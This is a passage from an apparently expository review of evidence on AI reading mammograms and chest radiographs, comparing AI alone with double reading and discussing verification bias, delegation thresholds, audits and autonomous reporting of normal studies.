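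In Stockholm's ScreenTrustCAD trial, which added an AI to double reading, the consensus meeting was much stricter with the AI than with radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the meeting recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Cancer was found in 22% of the women recalled from the first group and 3.4% of those recalled from the second. That is about 10 cancers per 1,000 women flagged only by the AI and 5 per 1,000 flagged by only one radiologist. The meeting may therefore have dismissed too many of the AI's flags, although the ones it dismissed were presumably less suspicious than the ones it acted on. The number of interval cancers among the dismissed women would be better evidence of whether it did.

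An AI can also find cancers missed at arbitration. Of the 11 extra cancers that de Vries and colleagues found in Aberdeen, four had gone to arbitration during routine reading, and the arbiters had cleared them. When readers later reviewed the cases the AI had flagged, they spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of them and recalled fewer than 1% of those women, but they recalled 31% of the few whose images they studied for more than two minutes. Readers probably looked longer because they had seen something suspicious, so longer reviews would not necessarily find more cancers.

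### Overlap on chest radiographs

The evidence for chest radiographs is more limited. *A Systematic Review* of AI for detecting lung nodules, small spots that can be cancer, describes a study in which the AI found 91 nodules that radiologists missed, and radiologists found 68 that the AI missed. Both missed the nodules of 89 patients. This suggests that the AI missed roughly half of what the radiologists missed, although the estimate combines a count of nodules with a count of patients.

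*Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* found much less overlap. Radiologists missed eight of 65 nodules or masses, and the AI detected seven of those eight. But eight is a very small number, and people annotated the images to create the reference standard. If they left out nodules too faint to see on a radiograph, the study would have excluded the cases that both the AI and the radiologists were most likely to miss.

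### What overlap means for each use of AI

AI can help a radiologist find, at most, the additional cancers that only the AI detects, which made up 12% of the total in the registry study. This limit is lower when the two find mostly the same cancers. Such overlap also makes the AI's agreement with the radiologist less informative, which the radiologists in the chest experiment failed to take into account.

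If an AI replaces one of two readers, the relevant comparison is how often a person and an AI miss the same cancer versus how often two people do. The British count of 231 cancers gained and 40 lost suggests that two people miss the same cancers more often, although the AI was also more sensitive than the first reader. A programme keeps that gain only if its arbiters can recognize the extra cancers.

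As a third reader, the AI can add only cancers that two people have missed, so even moderate overlap between its misses and theirs means more reviews and recalls for each extra cancer found. In Germany, it found 10 more cancers but sent 861 more women's mammograms to the consensus meeting, which led to 149 more recalls.

When an AI clears examinations alone, the extra cancers missed are those a radiologist would have caught. Radiologists found 21 of the AI's 47 misses in the registry study (45%), but only 38 of 183 among the survivors (21%). The more of the AI's misses radiologists also miss, the weaker the case for having a radiologist look again. A system that clears only the lowest-scoring examinations should miss fewer cancers, and these may be especially hard for people to find too. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, an AI failed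 to locate 13 cancerous lesions, and the median error rate of human readers on the same lesions was 63%.

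## AI alone compared with two human readers in breast screening

In most European programmes, an AI reading mammograms alone would replace two radiologists and the arbitration that settles their disagreements. Several products are about as accurate as a single radiologist. The evidence that any product matches the two radiologists' joint decision is weaker, and much of it depends on how researchers count cancers that nobody found at screening.

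### How researchers compare an AI with past readings

In a retrospective comparison, researchers run the AI on stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses they can look up, then compare its scores with the decisions radiologists made at the time. Because this doesn't change anyone's care, a study can cover a whole region's screening.

The Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 249,402 examinations from 2014 to 2018. Researchers searched national registries and found 2,033 breast cancers diagnosed after a recall, or within two years and before the next screen. Of these, 558 were interval cancers. An AI made by the company Lunit scored each examination from 0 to 100.

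An AI that finds more cancers than a radiologist may do so only because its threshold is more lenient. Researchers therefore usually match the two on either sensitivity or specificity and compare them on the other. The Danish AI matched the average first reader's sensitivity at a threshold of 79.75 and their specificity at 80.99.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 63.5% | 97.7% |
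| Second reader | 67.8% | 98.0% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 74.0% | 97.8% |
| AI, matched on sensitivity | 63.6% | 97.5% |
| AI, matched on specificity | 62.6% | 97.7% |

The AI did about as well as the first readers, but it missed about 230 more cancers than double reading at almost the same specificity. The first readers were also an easier comparison than the second readers because they tended to be less experienced. Radiologists with less than five years' experience did 57% of the first readings, while those with at least ten years did 68% of the second readings. The researchers also chose the AI's thresholds using the same examinations they tested it on, which a screening programme could not do in advance.

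### The first comparisons

In 2019, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues compared an AI with 101 radiologists from Europe and the United States on nine sets of mammograms from previous reader studies. They set the AI to the radiologists' average specificity. Schiaffino and colleagues report that it did better than 61% of the radiologists, even though it could not use earlier mammograms. Some of the radiologists were generalists, so this is weaker evidence than if all of them had been breast specialists.

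McKinney and colleagues tested an early version of Google's AI in 2020. They used British mammograms to choose a threshold for each group of readers they compared it with, then applied those thresholds to a separate American set. The AI was more accurate than single readers.

That year Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues (2020), in *External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Independent Assessment*, tested three products independently of their makers on a sample of 739 Swedish women with cancer and 8,066 without. According to summaries in Physician's Weekly and MDedge (2020), at the radiologists' specificity of 96.6% the best product found 81.9% of the cancers and the other two about 67%, while first readers found 77.4% and second readers 80.1%. The researchers counted cancers for only 12 months after screening, which partly explains why all these figures are higher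 than the Danish ones.

The UK's National Screening Committee then funded a review, *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021), which covered 12 studies of 131,822 women. Three of the studies compared 36 AI systems with the radiologists' original decisions. According to HealthDay (2021), 34 of the 36 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together. The BMJ (2021) reported the reviewers' conclusion that the evidence was "a long way from having the quality and quantity required" for clinical use. Counting systems this way gives weak and strong ones equal weight, so it is a poor guide to what the best product could do.

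AI alone also performed worse than radiologists in two large studies from 2022. Lauritzen and colleagues tested an AI on 114,421 examinations from the Copenhagen region (a figure from the review by Sossavi and colleagues). When the AI was set to match the sensitivity of the radiologists' joint decision, its specificity was significantly lower than theirs. In Germany, Leibig and colleagues chose a threshold meant to preserve a single radiologist's sensitivity, but the AI had both lower sensitivity and lower specificity than the radiologist. The German study excluded more than 35% of participants and reweighted a sample enriched with cancers, so its result may not represent ordinary screening.

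### Larger cohorts and conflicting results

By 2025, the results of comparing AI alone with radiologists depended on the type of study. Schiaffino and colleagues cite a review of 16 studies in which AI alone had a pooled AUC of 0.87 in reader studies of mammography, compared with 0.81 for radiologists. In studies that used the original readings of consecutive screening examinations, AI and radiologists performed similarly.

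The table compares AI alone with double reading in the Danish study and two larger or more recent ones. The Norwegian study, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, counted the 3% of examinations with the highest AI scores as positive. In the British study, Kelly and colleagues used a separate threshold for each screening service, chosen on earlier mammograms to favour sensitivity. The British sensitivity for double reading was calculated from the published detection rate.

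| | Denmark | Norway | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 249,402 | 1,017,208 | 115,973 |
| Follow-up | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years | 39 months, including the next screen |
| AI alone, sensitivity | 62.6% | 67.0% | 54.1% |
| AI alone, recall rate | 2.8% | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| Double reading, sensitivity | 74.0% | 76.7% | 46.5% |
| Double reading, recall rate | 2.7% | 3.2% | 4.0% |

In Denmark and Norway, AI alone found clearly fewer cancers than double reading at a similar recall rate. In Britain it found more, but it also recalled far more women. Kelly and colleagues called its specificity "non-inferior" to that of double reading, which means they could rule out a loss of more than five percentage points. That margin is generous because almost all the women screened are healthy, so even a small loss of specificity causes many more false alarms. The published rates imply about 6,500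 false alarms from the AI and 3,700 from double reading.

The AI's lead in sensitivity in Britain also comes almost entirely from cancers that radiologists found at the next screen, three years later. Among the other 1,212 cancers, the AI flagged about 884 and double reading found at least 876. The AI flagged a quarter of the next-screen cancers, but it marked the precise site in only 53% of those it flagged. It often marked the wrong place in interval cancers too.

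### Why two readers with arbitration are hard to match

A second reader raises sensitivity by catching cancers that the first one misses. The second reader also adds false alarms, but arbitration removes many of them. Among women in Denmark whose cases went to arbitration, the arbiters recalled 91.2% of those with cancer and cleared 52.5% of those without. Double reading was therefore 10.5 percentage points more sensitive than the first reader alone, with no loss of specificity.

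An AI working alone has no such check on its false alarms, so lowering its threshold to find more cancers also means recalling more women without cancer. In Norway, the top 3% of AI scores contained 67.0% of all cancers and the top 10% contained 80.1%. To match the 76.7% that double reading found, the AI would have had to flag between 3% and 10% of women, while the radiologists recalled 3.2%.

Showing arbiters the AI's flags could narrow the gap. In the arbitration study by Warren and colleagues, the first reader and the AI together had a sensitivity of 49.2% and a specificity of 96.8% after arbitration, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for two human readers. This arrangement halved the number of first and second readings but increased arbitrations by 53%.

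Studies that simulate arbitration can give misleading results. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) simulated replacing the second reader with AI in 275,900 British and Hungarian examinations. If the AI and the first reader disagreed, the researchers used the original arbitration decision or, if there was none, the original second reader's decision. So when the AI flagged a woman whom both readers had cleared, the simulated outcome was always no recall. Using AI could therefore miss cancers that the original double reading had found but could hardly ever add new ones, so the method partly caused the 1–3% fall in cancer detection across the four centres.

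### Cancers that only the AI would have found

Real retrospective data have a related problem called verification bias. A woman whom the radiologists cleared did not have a biopsy. If an AI later flags her stored mammogram, the study counts the flag as a false alarm unless a cancer is found some other way. The radiologists' decisions therefore determine who gets tested, even though the study is comparing those decisions with the AI's.

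Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 100 of them already have cancer. Double reading finds 70 of the cancers. The AI flags 60 of those 70, 15 of the 30 that the radiologists missed, and 285 healthy women. Of the 30 missed cancers, 12 cause symptoms before the next screen, and the next screen finds the other 18. The AI had flagged 6 of the 12 and 9 of the 18.

| Cancers the study counts | Known cancers | Sensitivity of double reading | Sensitivity of AI | Apparent false alarms by AI | Specificity of AI |
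|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 70 | 100% | 86% | 300 | 96.98% |
| Also interval cancers | 82 | 85% | 80% | 294 | 97.04% |
| Also cancers found at the next screen | 100 | 70% | 75% | 285 | 97.12% |

The AI is more sensitive than the two human readers, but without follow-up its sensitivity appears to be 14 percentage points lower than theirs. Verification bias lowers the AI's apparent specificity by only about 0.14 points, because only 15 of almost 10,000 women are misclassified. The bias has a larger effect on positive predictive value, the share of flagged women who have cancer, which appears to be 17% before follow-up and 21% after.

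Sensitivity also falls with longer follow-up in the real studies. Kelly and colleagues measured the AI's sensitivity as 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at screening and 54.1% when they counted all cancers diagnosed within 39 months. In Norway, including interval cancers lowered the AI's AUC from 0.974 to 0.921. In the Danish study, the AI set to the first readers' specificity was level with them until the researchers added 3,385 cancers found at the next screen or up to seven years after the first screen. The AI then found 35.1% of all the cancers, compared with 31.5% for the first readers.

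Long follow-up can also overstate the AI's accuracy. In the example, all 100 cancers existed on the day of the screening, but a tumour diagnosed seven years later may not have. If the AI flagged that woman by chance, the case still counts as a correct detection. The fairest figure probably lies between the short and long follow-up results. If only the AI flags a woman, testing her before she leaves the clinic is a more direct solution.

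### The ScreenTrustCAD trial

In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) reported on 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 whom a Stockholm hospital screened between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI each read every mammogram without seeing the others' results. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists who could see the AI's marks and scores discussed her case and decided whether to recall her.

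Because all three read every mammogram, the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found in the same women. The hospital's 11 breast radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience. The AI was a version of the Lunit product used in Denmark. The researchers chose it because it had done best in the comparison by Salim and colleagues. They set its threshold in advance using 6,625 earlier examinations, aiming for the AI and one radiologist to find 2% more cancers than two radiologists.

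| | Two radiologists | AI and one radiologist | AI as the only first reader | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to discussion | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Had a biopsy | 386 | 403 | 349 | 414 |
| Had cancer | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

The AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. The AI as the only first reader found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. This easily met the trial's standard of ruling out a loss of more than 15%. The researchers had based that margin on the gap in sensitivity between the best and worst quarters of radiologists. The AI alone found eight fewer invasive cancers than the two radiologists, but one more invasive cancer that was over 2 cm or had spread to lymph nodes.

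The AI and at least one radiologist both flagged 227 of the cancers. The AI alone flagged another 19, for a total of 246, and the radiologists alone flagged another 23, for a total of 250. In all 19 cases flagged only by the AI, it had marked the place where the biopsy found cancer. A retrospective study would have counted those 19 flags as false alarms until the cancers were diagnosed.

Dembrower and colleagues call the third arrangement "single reading by AI", but radiologists still made every recall decision. They chose not to recall 73% of the women the AI flagged. If every flagged woman had been recalled, the recall rate would have been 5.7%, compared with 2.9% under double reading.

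The radiologists in the discussion also knew what their colleagues had decided. They recalled few of the women flagged only by the AI, but the published totals imply that they recalled 61% of those flagged by both the AI and a radiologist. If the AI were the only first reader, they would have to assess all 3,162 women without knowing whether another radiologist would have flagged them. The researchers suggest that they might then recall more of the women with cancer whom only the AI had flagged, but they would probably also recall more healthy women. The 47% fall in recalls is therefore a doubtful guide to what a programme without human first readers would achieve.

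The trial could compare only the numbers of cancers found. Women whom neither the AI nor a radiologist flagged had no further tests, so the researchers could not calculate true sensitivity or specificity. They planned a 23-month follow-up to estimate them, but the follow-up cannot show how many interval cancers each arrangement would have produced, because all the women went through the same process. The results also come from one hospital with one make of mammography machine, and Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs.

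Later trials have not tested AI as the only first reader. Radiologists still read the mammograms in the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* and in Sweden's MASAI trial, which found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, according to HealthDay (2026).

### Differences between products, machines and women

In the study by Salim and colleagues, the best and worst products differed by 15 points, more than most of the products differed from a radiologist. A result for one product is therefore weak evidence about another.

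In Norway, as in the Swiss study, the AI's performance varied between machines. Its AUC, with interval cancers included, was 0.927 on Siemens machines, 0.921 on Hologic, 0.900 on Philips and 0.895 on GE. Each centre had its own radiologists and population, so the machines may not explain all the difference. In the study by Warren and colleagues, replacing the second reader with AI lowered sensitivity by 5.7 percentage points on Siemens images. Only 35 cancers were involved, so this could be chance. It could also reflect the AI's training, because Siemens machines produced only 0.9% of the training images but make up 16% of the machines in the English programme.

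An AI's recall rate can change even between an older and a newer mammography machine from the same manufacturer. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on its successor. They then ran the AI on 9,266 new examinations at 12 London sites without letting its output affect care. They had set its thresholds using mammograms from about 2016. At the two services that ran the sites, the AI flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

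Upgrades to a machine's software can cause similar shifts, and a programme without human readers would have to detect them from the AI's output. A sudden rise in recalls would be obvious within weeks, but a fall in sensitivity might go unnoticed until interval cancers appeared.

AI alone seems to compare best with radiologists at women's first screens, when they have no earlier mammograms. Among 16,104 such women in the British study, the AI recalled 7.1%, the first readers 11.8% and double reading 8.5%. The AI flagged slightly more cancers than the first readers, although the difference could be due to chance. At later screens, when readers could compare the images with earlier ones, the AI had the highest recall rate of the three.

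Breast density may also affect how AI compares with radiologists. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, the AI tended to find fewer cancers than radiologists in heterogeneously dense breasts, the second-densest of four categories, but did better in the densest. Its specificity was higher than theirs at every density.

The evidence does not cover all women. The Stockholm trial excluded those with breast implants because nobody had validated the AI for them. The AI in Warren and colleagues' study could not process 8.7% of examinations, mostly because of implants or a non-standard number of images, so those examinations would still need two human readers.

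Kelly and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for any ethnic or income group, but some groups were too small for a firm conclusion. They estimate that checking whether an AI performs equally well in a group requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening. Their sample of women of mixed ethnicity included only 21 cancers.

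## Deciding which studies the AI reports alone

An AI that is less accurate than two radiologists across a whole screening programme may still be reliable on the mammograms it scores as least likely to show cancer. A hospital could let it report only those and have radiologists read the rest. How safe this is depends on where the hospital sets the threshold and on whether anyone would notice the AI's mistakes.

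### From score to report

Images that the AI cannot process get no score and go straight to a radiologist. If a study scores below the threshold, the system issues a normal report. Otherwise, a radiologist reads the study, with or without the AI's output. Someone should later audit a sample of the automatically reported studies for missed disease.

The AI clears a chest radiograph only if the score for every finding is below its threshold. If it scores eight findings, and each score wrongly exceeds its threshold in 5% of healthy patients, the AI clears only 66% of healthy patients (0.95⁸), assuming the errors are independent. Adding findings makes the system safer but leaves more radiographs for radiologists to read.

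### A rule for dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues used their experiment to work out who should read which cases. For each AI score, their rule picks AI alone, an unaided radiologist or an AI-assisted radiologist, whichever has the lowest value of

cost of a missed finding × expected decision loss + cost of reading time

The decision loss counts each missed finding as one and each false alarm as about half. The researchers set the cost of reading time at $10 per patient when a radiologist takes part, roughly what they had paid, and at zero when the AI reads alone.

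Suppose that, among patients with a certain AI score, the AI misses 3 findings per 100 patients and an unaided radiologist misses 1. The radiologist prevents 0.02 missed findings per patient, so paying her $10 per patient is worthwhile if a missed finding costs more than $500 ($10 ÷ 0.02).

For airspace opacity, the rule gives almost every case to AI alone when a missed finding costs less than $100. At $100, a radiologist would have to prevent the equivalent of 10 missed findings per 100 patients to justify the fee. That would be difficult, since unaided radiologists' errors added up to about 12.4 per 100.

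Missing a serious disease surely costs far more than $100. As that cost rises, the rule sends more cases to radiologists, but their share levels off at about 51%. For the remaining cases, involving a radiologist would not improve the decisions even if her time were free. Most of the 51% go to radiologists who do not see the AI's output. The most accurate division of cases reduced errors and saved $4.90 per patient compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case.

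The division of cases would be very different if radiologists correctly combined the AI's evidence with their own. They would then see the AI's output on every case they read. Even if a missed finding cost $10,000, AI alone would decide 21% of cases, because on those such a radiologist would always reach the same decision as the AI.

The rule handles one finding at a time, which makes the potential savings in radiologists' work look larger than they are. A radiologist who opens an image to look for one finding has to look at all of it. If AI could decide half the cases for each of two unrelated findings, AI alone could report only the quarter of radiographs where it could decide both. It would also be reporting that some findings are present, which is a bigger step than clearing a normal study.

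The rule also leaves out the work that the AI's decisions create, such as extra recalls. Hovda and colleagues warn that these recalls could cancel out the reading time saved in Norway.

Which studies the AI should report alone depends largely on the value a health service puts on avoiding a missed case. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* models British breast screening and measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year in full health. In the model, replacing both readers with AI saved £160 per woman over her lifetime, and replacing one saved £31. Keeping one human reader therefore cost £129 per woman and gained her 0.0001 QALYs, or just under an hour of healthy life. That is about £1.3 million per QALY, whereas the evaluation valued a QALY at £20,000.

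In this model, women were slightly better off with AI alone than with two readers. The studies in Denmark and Norway give reason to doubt this result, because AI alone found fewer cancers there at a similar recall rate.

### Decision referral

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a two-threshold design they call decision referral. The AI clears mammograms that score below the lower threshold, and a radiologist reads the rest without seeing the AI's output. If she calls a mammogram normal but its score is above the upper threshold, the system gives her a warning, which the researchers call a safety net.

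They simulated this on past German mammograms. In the main version, they set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of healthy women scored below it. They then applied both thresholds to two screening sites whose images had not been used to develop the AI, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. The AI cleared 63% of the normal examinations. The combination found 89.8% of the cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist alone and 84.6% for AI alone. The combination also had the highest specificity, at 94.3%.

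The table shows the results at the same sites when the researchers changed the lower threshold and kept the upper one at a stricter setting, with 99% of healthy women scoring below it.

| Cancers meant to score above the lower threshold | Normal examinations cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 44.5% | 89.6% | 94.0% |
| 98% | 53.1% | 89.3% | 94.4% |
| 97% | 63.0% | 88.4% | 95.0% |
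| 95% | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Radiologist alone | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |

All of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the safety net. Clearing examinations can only lower a radiologist's sensitivity, because she no longer reads some examinations in which she would have found cancer. A hospital that used only the lower threshold would save the same reading time but find slightly fewer cancers than before.

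The safety net would probably provide less benefit in practice than in the simulation, which assumes that radiologists accept every warning. In the London arbitration study, radiologists dismissed many of the AI's correct flags. The simulation also assumes that radiologists would read the referred mammograms just as they had read the full mix. Vara, a company that develops mammography AI, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

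The results apply to one reader in a programme where a second radiologist still reads everything. Leibig and colleagues suggest that both readers could use the system, which would remove about 126 of every 200 readings. But both would then rely on the same AI, so no radiologist would read any study with cancer that it reported as normal. The study included only cancers that the original double reading had found. At the 97% setting, a programme that used the AI for both readers would miss about 3% of them.

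### Whether to show radiologists the AI's output

In all these designs, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the uncertain ones. It is less clear whether people should see the AI's output on those uncertain cases.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with a task outside medicine, judging whether statements from Wikipedia were true. They first measured how accurate 1,501 people were at each level of the AI's confidence. When the AI put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, it was more accurate alone than people who saw that probability. When the AI's probability was 50%, it was no better than chance, while people were right 62% of the time. They then used these results to design several ways of dividing the work between people and the AI, and tested them on about 2,000 other people.

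| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People with AI | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with AI | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and AI raised accuracy, but showing people the AI's output on their share made almost no difference. This makes sense, since an AI estimate close to 50% gives people little information. The AI was GPT-4o. In a 2026 revision, the researchers estimated that with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best design would still leave some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than AI alone.

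In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) used readings from the chest radiograph experiment to train a second neural network to choose who should read each case. The readings came from 159 of the radiologists, working without clinical history. Unlike the earlier rule, the network used the image as well as the AI's score. The researchers trained it on 259 patients and tested it on the other 65.

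Each reading scored up to 1, with higher scores for probabilities closer to the panel's answer. The researchers subtracted a penalty whenever a radiologist took part. With a penalty of 0.02, for example, involving a radiologist was worthwhile only if it brought the probability at least two percentage points closer to the panel's answer. The table shows how the network divided the 65 test patients.

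| Cost of a reading | Finding | AI alone | Unaided radiologist | AI-assisted radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Airspace opacity | 4 | 39 | 22 |
| 0 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 14 | 4 | 47 |
| 0.02 | Airspace opacity | 30 | 29 | 6 |
| 0.02 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | Airspace opacity | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 65 | 0 | 0 |

When reading was free, the network sent most of the heart cases to AI-assisted radiologists, but this division of cases scored 0.768, the same as AI alone. Since involving radiologists didn't help, the choice doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result that cases should rarely go to both. For airspace opacity, involving radiologists raised the score from 0.697 with AI alone to 0.795, and they read most of their cases without the AI's output. With only 65 test patients, these results are rough,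 but they suggest that the best division depends on the finding.

### What a clearing threshold lets through

Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 700 of them have cancer. An AI clears 60,000 women, 21 of whom have cancer. Its negative predictive value is 59,979 ÷ 60,000, or 99.965%.

The 60% of women whom the AI cleared had only 21 of the cancers, or 3%. Clearing 60,000 women at random would miss 420 cancers and still give a negative predictive value of 99.3%.

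The average also understates the risk for the last women cleared, whose scores are just below the threshold. The clearance rates in the German study give a rough estimate. With 700 cancers per 100,000 women, a threshold meant to catch 97% of cancers would clear about 63,000 women, 21 of them with cancer, or one in 3,000. Loosening it to 95% would clear another 10,800 women, 14 of them with cancer, or one in 770. These extra women would be about four times as likely to have cancer as those already cleared, even though the overall negative predictive value would still be above 99.9%.

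If two radiologists each spent 25 seconds, the Norwegian median for a first reading, on each of the 60,000 examinations, they would need about 830 hours, or 40 hours for each of the 21 cancers. At the $3.60 per minute that Agarwal and colleagues use for radiologists' time, that is about $8,600 per cancer. The true cost would be higher, because the radiologists would miss some of the 21 cancers and recall some healthy women. Under the delegation rule, a programme that values finding a cancer at more than this true cost should keep having radiologists read these examinations or choose a stricter threshold.

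A threshold that suits recall decisions can be poor for clearing mammograms. Blum and colleagues chose theirs with the Youden index, which maximises sensitivity plus specificity. Their sample had 130 women with cancer and 22,543 without, so the index gives one missed cancer the same weight as about 173 false alarms. That might be reasonable if each false alarm means a recall. In a clearing system, a false alarm means only that a radiologist reads the mammogram, so a programme should accept many more of them to avoid one miss.

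### How many cleared studies to check

An audit can find no missed cancers even when some exist. If a share *p* of cleared women have cancer, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Finding no cancers in 3,000 cleared examinations is therefore compatible with a rate of about 1 in 1,000, or 60 cancers among the 60,000 women, nearly three times the number in the example.

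If the audit does find missed cancers, it must be larger to support the same conclusion.

| Missed cancers in the sample | Sample needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A hospital cannot know in advance how many misses it will find. If the rate were 21 in 60,000, as in the example, the hospital would have to check about 11,000 examinations to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it checked only examinations with scores just under the threshold, it would find more misses per hour of work, but the result would apply only to women with those scores.

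These numbers hold only if the check finds every cancer, but a radiologist who rereads the mammograms will overlook some. If she catches 45% of the AI's misses, as radiologists did in the registry study, finding none in 3,000 is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 450. Rereading is still a fair way to measure how many more cancers a programme misses without a radiologist, since the cancers she overlooks would have gone undetected anyway.

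Matching all 60,000 women with a cancer registry would give a more complete count, but only after years of follow-up. Even then, chance alone would leave considerable uncertainty, because a count of 21 is compatible with a true average anywhere from 13 to 32.

### What shifts a threshold after installation

Leibig and colleagues set a threshold at which AI alone matched radiologists' sensitivity on one set of German mammograms. At that threshold, the AI was 1.5 percentage points less sensitive than the radiologists on new women from the same sites, a difference that could be due to chance, and 2.6 points less sensitive at new sites.

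*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* covers 498 machines, most of those in the British screening programme. The machines differed in their image-processing software, processing settings, radiation doses and parts, such as the paddles that compress the breast. Software versions also changed over time, so the images used to train an AI may look different from those a hospital produces today. The audit did not measure how much these differences affect any AI.

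A shift towards lower scores, like that seen with the Philips machine in the Swiss study, is more dangerous than a shift towards higher ones because it would lead the AI to clear more women with cancer. Higher scores, like those from newer machines in the London trial by Kelly and colleagues, would only send more mammograms to radiologists.

A change in patients can also make the AI miss more cancers, even if the AI and its threshold stay the same. Suppose a hospital uses the AI from the example in a clinic for women with symptoms, 5% of whom have cancer. If it still clears 3% of women with cancer and 60% of healthy women, it will clear 150 women with cancer per 100,000 examined instead of 21, or about one in every 380 women cleared.

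A change in the share of studies that the AI clears is the quickest warning of a shift. After 1,000 examinations, a hospital can estimate this share to within about three percentage points, so a jump from 60% to 70% would be obvious. The hospital can then adjust the threshold to restore the usual share, but restoring it does not show that the AI still catches as many cancers. Kelly and colleagues recommend a minimum of 150 cancers for checking performance in a group of women. At 7 cancers per 1,000 women, a hospital would have to screen more than 20,000 women on a new machine to reach that number.

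Autonomous reporting makes these checks harder. While radiologists read every mammogram, they find cancers in some that the AI scored low, and the hospital can count how many of those cancers the AI would have cleared. Once radiologists stop reading the low-scoring mammograms, the hospital can no longer make that comparison.

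## Automatic reporting of normal chest radiographs

When an AI clears images that nobody else reads, its work is hard to check. A silent trial avoids this problem by running the AI on live cases without letting its output affect care, while radiologists still read every image. Their reports then show which findings would have gone unreported if the AI had worked alone. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month silent trial at five NHS hospital sites, covering 63,083 adult chest radiographs.

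### What the AI missed in five NHS hospitals

The software, Annalise CXR Enterprise, classed 12,422 radiographs (20%) as normal. A language-processing program sorted the radiologists' reports into normal and abnormal, and 94% of the radiographs the AI had cleared also had normal reports. The published percentages imply about 750 disagreements. Many of these were probably not the AI's mistakes, because the researchers excluded 412 discrepant cases in which the language-processing program had mislabelled the report. Experts reviewed the rest and found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly subtle or overlapping lesions. The ribs, heart and large blood vessels cover parts of the lung on a chest radiograph and can easily obscure a small tumour.

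In the study by Storey and colleagues, the AI cleared 20% of the 63,083 radiographs and made significant misses on 31 of those it cleared, a rate of 0.25%. Storey and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% because they divide by all the radiographs, including the 80% that a radiologist would still have read.

The count excludes disease that the radiologist also missed, so 31 is a fair estimate of the additional significant findings the five sites would miss in a year if no radiologist read these 12,422 radiographs.

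The AI reached a sensitivity of 97% by flagging most of the radiographs, and its specificity was only 35%. A flag was weak evidence of disease, since 57% of the flagged radiographs had an abnormal report, compared with about 47% of all the radiographs.

### The Danish studies

Two earlier Danish studies set out the approach. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit and certified in Europe for autonomous reporting. They used radiographs of 1,529 patients, taken at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region in January 2020. Three chest radiologists set the reference standard, classing 1,100 radiographs as abnormal and 429 as completely normal.

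ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 normal radiographs, which made up 7.8% of all the radiographs. Among outpatients the share was 11.6%, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023). ChestLink also cleared 10 abnormal radiographs. Nine had only trivial findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth, from a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness, showed very faint signs of pneumonia that the hospital's own report also missed. A CT scan revealed the pneumonia about five hours later.

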